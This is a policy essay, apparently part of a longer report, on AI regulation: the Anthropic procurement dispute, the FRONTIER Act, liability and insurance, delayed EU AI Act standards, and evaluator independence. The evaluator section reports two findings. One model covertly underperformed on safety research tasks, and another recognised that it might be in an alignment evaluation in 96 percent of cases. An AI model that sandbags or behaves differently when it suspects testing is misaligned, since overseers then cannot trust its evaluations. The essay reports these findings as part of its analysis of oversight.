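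Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with it. The department used two statutes for its formal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department by two votes to one |
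| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism and had no evidence that it would sabotage its model | The department reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing authorised work |
| Effect | The government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic were unlawful | The department may remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work |

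*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) gives the appeals court's reason. According to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), the government had argued that the two designations were separate actions, so the second ruling does not cancel the first. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

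The measures threatened much more revenue than the contract was worth. Anthropic told the California court that they would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. These are Anthropic's own estimates, but the government did not rebut them. Most of that money would have come from contractors and other customers, not from the department. Contractors may also go further than the law requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely.

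The department's supporters have a serious argument, since an army can't plan operations around a tool whose maker may object to a mission. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the department, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

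That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to call the company a saboteur. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, said the department was free to buy elsewhere, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers never raised such concerns. Lin also found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it, and that the department tested each new model before using it. The day after the formal designation, the official who had written the case for it told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

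The dispute shows that purchasing can serve political ends, and that a government may want fewer safety limits than its supplier does. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* warns that contractors could become more careful about publicising disagreements with the department. Officials and the public would then hear less from the people who know a model's faults best.

### Paying someone to go first

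Some safety technology faces the first-buyer problem that held back personal rapid transit. Examples include tools that examine a model's internal computations for signs of deception, and chips that make model weights much harder to steal. Laboratories have less incentive to go first than cities did, because much of the benefit goes to the public and a laboratory may gain little even from a mature tool.

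A government could pay for development with a grant, or it could make an advance purchase commitment, a promise to buy the product at a set price if it works. Suppose a tool costs 40 to develop and has a 25 percent chance of working. The developer will try if success would bring a profit of at least 160 before that cost:

25% × 160 = 40

The expected cost to the public is the same as a grant of 40, but the public pays nothing if the tool fails. The developer, who usually knows the odds better than an official, decides whether to try. In practice the promised payment would have to be larger, because investors want to be paid for taking the risk.

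In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation put $1.5 billion into an advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers supplied the vaccines, but they had already developed them or were close to doing so. The scheme is therefore better evidence that such commitments can expand supply than that they can lead to inventions.

Proposals for AI safety have mostly asked governments to fund the work or to prefer safer products. In a 2025 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Matteo Pistillo proposed that agencies fund research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and favour interpretable models when they buy AI for sensitive work. In *The Great Refactor* (2025), Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry asked for $100 million to fund an organisation that would use AI to rewrite widely used open-source code in safer programming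 languages. No single firm has much reason to pay for this rewriting, because every firm uses the code.

An advance commitment would suit some of this work better than the rest, because the buyer has to define success before anyone has built the product. UMTA failed at this step with its "proven hardware". Vaccine buyers could rely on clinical trials and medical regulators. Engineers can also check whether rewritten code has a given kind of flaw, or hire people to try to steal weights from a chip. Nobody has an agreed test for whether a tool detects deception in a model that may be trying to defeat it, so a buyer who commits to such a tool could end up paying for one that passes the buyer's test but misses the deception.

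Legislators can also create demand by law, as Congress did for train control. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, would make the largest AI developers hire licensed outside verifiers. Because they would all have to hire them at the same time, none would gain by waiting.

### Who must prove that a model is dangerous

California requires a robotaxi company to file a safety case before it can deploy. Neither European law nor American federal law is as strict about general-purpose AI models. A company can release one without prior approval, and officials who object have to intervene afterwards.

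The EU has the strongest power now in force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and tell the company behind it to fix a breach or reduce a serious risk. It can also tell the company to restrict the model's sale in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A company that ignores the Commission risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must judge a measure necessary and appropriate, and the company can challenge its decision in the EU's courts.

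President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 setting up federal reviews of new frontier models, the most capable ones. The reviews are voluntary, according to Mollenkamp, a reporter for CQ Roll Call. Two proposals would go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and it is pending in a House committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. The other is a draft that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers, which Politico published in October.

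| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| What officials must show | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | A detailed case, which the court judges without deferring to the department |
| When the developer is heard | Before the order if there is time, otherwise at a fast hearing afterwards | Before any order |
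| How long a block lasts | 45 days on a preliminary finding, 90 days on a full one, renewable only on a fresh finding | Up to the court |
| Who checks the models | Verifiers licensed by the government | Evaluators who register themselves |

Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the details of the first proposal, and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) gives most of those of the second, Anthropic's draft. Both put the burden of proof on the government and set a similar threshold of about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Under both, an outside evaluator who finds an imminent risk has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that Anthropic's draft would let laboratories pay their evaluators, as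 long as the payment did not depend on the result.

The order of events matters because a dangerous model can do harm while lawyers argue. Suppose a 45-day block costs the developer and its customers $100 million a day, and the feared catastrophe would cost $300 billion. The block is worthwhile if the chance that it prevents the catastrophe is above:

(45 × $100 million) ÷ $300 billion = 1.5 percent

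A judge who required proof that a catastrophe was more likely than not would refuse the block if the probability were 10 percent, or even 40 percent. FRONTIER's summary refers to a "foreseeable, material risk" without giving a figure, so much would depend on how officials and judges interpret those words.

Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft on these grounds. Hashim reports that the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators who needed no licence would compete to offer the least bothersome audit. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim considers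 its provisions on security and on models that escape containment better than FRONTIER's. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the part that overrides state law.

Anthropic obviously benefits from being hard to stop, but an administration also recently tried to cut it off. Under FRONTIER, a secretary whom the president can fire at will would have the power to suspend a model. The time limits and the hearing reduce the danger of abuse without making the government wait for a judge while a model is doing damage. That seems a better balance than requiring a trial before any order, though a 45-day suspension on a false pretext could still badly hurt a company.

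Another objection is that permits protect incumbents, because a large company can afford compliance staff and a new rival may not be able to. FRONTIER addresses this by placing stricter requirements on larger developers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, only companies with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years need a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are adequate. Smaller developers mainly have to publish reports and disclose serious incidents.

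The bill leaves a gap in coverage because it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models with less computing, and some of those models will fall outside the law.

FRONTIER is unusual in covering what a laboratory does with a model before release. The secretary could suspend a model's development or internal use, whereas the EU's power is mainly over models already on the market. But officials would need to know what was happening inside the laboratory, and *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for doing little to set up the body that would run it.

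The fines are modest for companies of this size. Breaking an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and most other breaches up to $1 million. Anthropic was spending about $109 million a day on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so those maximums are roughly 9 percent and 1 percent of one day's bill. The criminal penalty for wilfully breaking an emergency order is probably the stronger deterrent.

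### Liability and what it leaves out

Making companies pay for the harm they cause gives them a reason to prevent it, without officials having to decide in advance which precautions are best. Uncertainty about liability made carmakers wary of automated highways in the 1990s, but it has not stopped AI companies from releasing products. Carmakers could keep selling ordinary cars, whereas AI laboratories have no older product to sell instead.

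Courts have begun to treat chatbots like other products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide, and held that the app could count as a defectively designed product. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the reasoning.

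Since January 2026, California has barred companies that build or use AI from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. A new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and does not cover purely financial losses. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove carelessness in AI cases. In the United States, FRONTIER would not override laws that apply to everyone, so ordinary claims for negligence and defective products should remain available.

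Liability applies only after harm, and it works worst for the largest harms. If a company worth $50 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $500 billion of damage, its owners stand to lose at most a tenth of that amount.

expected harm to the public = 1% × $500 billion = $5 billion

expected cost to the company = 1% × $50 billion = $0.5 billion

The company would refuse to pay $1 billion for a precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would be worth $5 billion to the public. This gap is wider for smaller companies. FRONTIER would therefore place its lightest duties on smaller developers, which lawsuits deter least.

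In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed, as a partial remedy, that courts award extra damages when a smaller case reveals a risk of harm too large for anyone to pay for. A company would then pay some of the cost of a catastrophe before it happened. He also suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. Insurers would have a reason to inspect laboratories beforehand and charge careless ones more, because they would have to pay for accidents.

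Insurers have so far been cautious. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Insurers may be cautious partly because many customers rely on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $10 million AI claim. The expected bill is $100 million a year whether or not the claims are connected. If the claims are independent, about ten firms will claim each year and the bill will rarely pass $200 million. If claims arise only when a faulty model update hits every firm at once, the insurer will on average pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

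Nuclear power raised a similar problem. American law requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and to pay into a shared fund after a large accident, and it caps their total liability. A similar scheme would make AI insurable, but victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the cap.

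## Standards, evaluators and deadlines in AI regulation

Contracts, permits and lawsuits all depend on somebody deciding when an AI system is safe enough. Regulators need a definition of "safe enough", people who can apply it and a date from which it binds. The transport programmes had trouble with all three. UMTA never defined "proven hardware", the automated highway consortium had to judge the system it was promoting, and officials fixed Morgantown's opening date before they had a finished design. AI regulation is also an ambitious programme with many parties and an immature technology, so it could fail in the same ways. But it consists mostly of documents, which are easier to change than physical infrastructure.

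### How Europe fills in its AI law

The EU's AI Act puts many of its strictest duties on companies that provide "high-risk" systems, including AI for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. These duties are general. A provider must manage risks and use suitable data, for example, but the Act does not set a required number of tests or a maximum error rate for a hiring program. Engineers are supposed to find such details in harmonised standards, technical documents that the EU accepts as a way of complying with a law.

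The EU has written product law like this since 1985. The European Commission described the procedure in its February 2026 reply to a complaint about the AI standards.

1. The Commission asks a recognised standards organisation to write standards for particular parts of a law. For AI it asked CEN and CENELEC, private organisations that bring together Europe's national standards bodies.
2. A committee of experts writes the drafts. The AI committee, JTC 21, dates from June 2021. Seven Commission officials follow its work and advise on the law, but they do not draft or vote.
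3. The national bodies invite public comments on each draft and then normally vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and, if it is satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the law. The European Parliament and national governments can still object to the standard.

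A company may show that it complies with the law without following the standards, so a late standard makes compliance more expensive and less certain, but not impossible. In this respect AI is easier to regulate than European train control, because two companies can manage risk differently without causing each other trouble.

### Why the standards ran late

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the EU published the Act, so the experts began work while legislators were still changing the law. European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act*, lists an original deadline of April 2025 and a new one of August 2025, which the Commission set that June. The committee missed both. The second deadline was never realistic, because CEN and CENELEC had said in April that the work would run into 2026 (Euronews, 2025).

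In a presentation to the Council of the EU, the standards bodies said they had missed their deadlines because the subject was complex and new, consensus took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard. More than 300 experts from 24 countries attended the committee's meeting in Norway in May 2025, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025). But the standards bodies' own explanations leave out the quality of the drafts. When a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

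The committee could not copy an existing standard either. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but ruled it unsuitable because its idea of risk was too different from the AI Act's. ISO standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act focuses on harm to people.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. They asked the committee to let a small group of experienced members finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They also allowed a draft to skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well, and postponed proposals unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness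 Newsletter* (2025). MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that several of the people most involved objected. The law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) adds that committee members feared the change could undermine consensus.

The highway consortium kept its consensus rules and reacted slowly when its sponsor changed course, whereas CEN and CENELEC relaxed theirs. This somewhat reduced the legitimacy of standards that will work almost like law.

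### A new date, six days before the old one

Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The standards bodies showed the Council a timeline in which the first standards would arrive in the third or fourth quarter of that year, so companies might have had to comply before they had standards to follow.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties start only when standards and other support were ready, or on a final date if they were still not ready, as ETUC's newsletter explained the following month. Legislators preferred fixed dates. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June 2026, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that it took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

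| High-risk AI | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the Act lists, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The official text on EUR-Lex attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to governments that were slow to set up national enforcement authorities. Finishing the standards on time might therefore not have been enough to keep the original date.

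Fixed dates give companies a better reason to finish the standards, which their employees help to write. Suppose complying costs a company 1 a month with a standard and 3 a month without one. If the duties wait for the standard, each month of delay saves the company 1, but if they start on a fixed date, each month of delay after that date costs it an extra 2. The Commission's version would therefore have rewarded a company for slowing the drafting, though there is no evidence that any company did so on purpose.

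The fixed date has this effect only if companies believe it. If they think there is a chance *p* that legislators will postpone the duties again, a month of delay is worth:

(p × 1) − ((1 − p) × 2) = 3p − 2

This is positive when *p* is above two-thirds. The EU has now moved a date at the last moment, as Congress did for positive train control, so companies have some reason to expect it to do so again.

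Banks welcomed the postponement, according to Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, although from August they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but she describes the changes as mostly cosmetic and thinks the EU only gave itself more time.

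### One standard in force

By late 2026 one harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, was in force. It sets out how a provider should build a quality management system, meaning its procedures for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Because the standard covers how a company organises itself, CEN-CENELEC's claim in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything" seems overstated. The standards closest to what an AI system does, including risk management, are still unfinished.

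DIN (2026), the German standards body, invited comments on the risk management draft from 11 September to 11 November 2026. EN 18286 went out for comment at the end of October 2025 and gained legal effect about eleven and a half months later. At the same pace, the risk management standard would gain legal effect in late August 2027. That would miss the end-2026 target and leave companies only about three months to apply the standard before the first high-risk duties begin.

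The EU has been able to regulate large general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, without harmonised standards. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for them. It relies instead on a code of practice, which independent experts wrote in less than a year with input from about a thousand participants. Companies that follow the code do not get the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would give them, but this part of the Act kept its original deadlines. The experts could settle disagreements themselves instead of waiting for consensus, which probably helped. They also had an easier job, because the code concerns a few large companies and can be less precise than a product standard.

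### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominated the drafting of AI standards. It wanted the committee to publish its minutes and disclose who employs its members, and it wanted consultants to name their clients.

The Commission replied, citing a questionnaire, that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. It also considered a central role for industry reasonable, since companies have the technical knowledge and will use the standards. But the questionnaire does not resolve the complaint, because the Commission admitted it had no record of the experts' employers. An "independent" expert may be a consultant whose clients are unknown. A headcount also doesn't show who does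 the drafting, which takes time that a company can pay for more easily than a charity can.

Some outside groups do have influence. A small-business organisation chairs the working group that produced EN 18286, and trade unions lead a task group on widening participation. The consumer organisation ANEC helped to write EN 18286 and expects it to give consumers stronger protection (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026).

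In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, told the Commission that the lack of public minutes and membership lists mattered because the standards become part of EU law. In November she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission properly reviews the standards before approving them, but she suggested ways to make the process more open (European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026)). The Commission had meanwhile proposed changes to make standard-setting faster and bring in more small companies, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Those aims conflict if consensus stays the rule, because every extra participant also has to agree.

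### Laboratories that mark their own work

Even a good standard needs somebody to apply it, and AI laboratories mostly test their own models. Help Net Security reported that in November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. Anthropic also sells the model, so it has the same conflicting mandate that hurt the highway consortium.

Laboratories do sometimes publish results that embarrass them. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had covertly underperformed on some safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16 percent when it was framed as capabilities research.

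A conflict of interest can make an evaluator miss more dangerous models. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and no evaluator ever fails a safe one. An independent evaluator might miss 2 of the 10, while one with a stake in the result might miss 6.

chance that a model passed by the independent evaluator is dangerous = 2 ÷ 92 ≈ 2 percent

chance that a model passed by the other evaluator is dangerous = 6 ÷ 96 ≈ 6 percent

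A pass from the second evaluator still lowers the chance that a model is dangerous, which was 10 percent before any test. But if either evaluator fails a model, the model is dangerous. Outsiders should therefore believe a laboratory much more readily when it reports that its own model is dangerous than when it reports that the model is safe.

### Public institutes with two jobs

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the science and technology department, which also tries to attract AI investment. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced on the same day an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. The department was therefore testing Anthropic's models while considering them for government use.

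The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on companies' consent, but it gets deep access. In December 2026 it reported on tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards off. Both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the models' hacking ability.

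This is some evidence that the department's interest in investment has not softened the institute's findings. The test was easy, because OpenAI had already published the rating. A harder test would be an alarming result that the company disputed, or that concerned a model ministers were about to buy.

Even an entirely independent evaluator with access to a model can get the wrong answer if the model behaves differently when it detects a possible test. When the institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

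The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. In June 2025 the department renamed the centre, previously the AI Safety Institute, and told it to test AI systems for security risks and to represent American interests against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. That September the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones on performance, cost and security, and the Commerce Secretary used the finding to promote American AI. The finding may well have been correct, but readers have reason to wonder whether the department would have publicised the opposite result as eagerly.

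American companies give the centre access through voluntary agreements. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend models, which would put promotion, testing and enforcement under one official. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, so in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the regulation to a separate body.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, leaves these arrangements largely unchanged. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did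 not sign.

"Where appropriate" is as vague as UMTA's "proven hardware", which let officials refuse every city because they controlled the money. Here the vagueness benefits the companies, who control the models and can refuse an outside tester. A later agreement could remove most of this freedom by specifying which kinds of model need a test and who chooses the tester.

### Deadlines from summits

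On 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do nearly all the work and answer for the result.

A year is very short for agreeing on binding rules. The EU took more than three years to get from a proposal to a published AI Act, even though its members already shared a parliament and a court. Governments could agree on principles in a year, but the G20 countries already did that in 2019. A new text would add something if it contained a promise specific enough that others could tell when a government or company had broken it, such as reporting a serious incident within a set number of days.

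Britain's plan comes closer to this. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Outsiders could verify the disclosure and independent checks. But the compact risks repeating Morgantown's dedication, which officials held on time with very little to show. A host government needs something for leaders to sign, and the easiest way to get it is to remove whatever they disagree about.

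### Rules are easier to change than guideways

An early or hurried rule does less harm if officials can correct it cheaply. In the earlier example of three rival designs, it was better to wait a year because an immediate choice had a two-in-three chance of being wrong, at a lifetime cost of 90. Suppose instead that the mistake becomes obvious to everyone two years into the system's 30-year life and costs 10 to correct. Two years of the wrong design cost 6, so a wrong choice costs 16 in total.

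expected cost of choosing now = 2/3 × (6 + 10) ≈ 11

Regulators in this position should write the rule now and fix it later. The Digital Omnibus went from proposal to law in about eight months, faster than any city could have moved a guideway, which suggests that the EU can fix its rules.

But a revision that is easy for legislators can still harm other people. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to, much as German freight companies that adopted train control early had to pay for it twice. The loss is probably smaller this time, because documents and software are easier to convert than locomotives. Someone rejected by a faulty hiring program in early 2027 will lack the safeguards that the original deadline would have provided. Revision also cannot correct every mistake. If a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model because the rules allow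 it, a better rule the next year will not bring them back.

Deadlines can also force people to act, as the one for positive train control eventually did. In that case, Congress had settled who had to comply, what the equipment had to do and who could impose fines. The AI Act defines which companies must comply and sets fines, but the detailed instructions for most high-risk duties are still in draft. The UN's call does not yet settle who must comply, what they must do or who can fine them.

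Britain's deadline may delay its own AI law. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The bill needs only Parliament's consent, while the compact needs the agreement of the whole G20, including the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Call.
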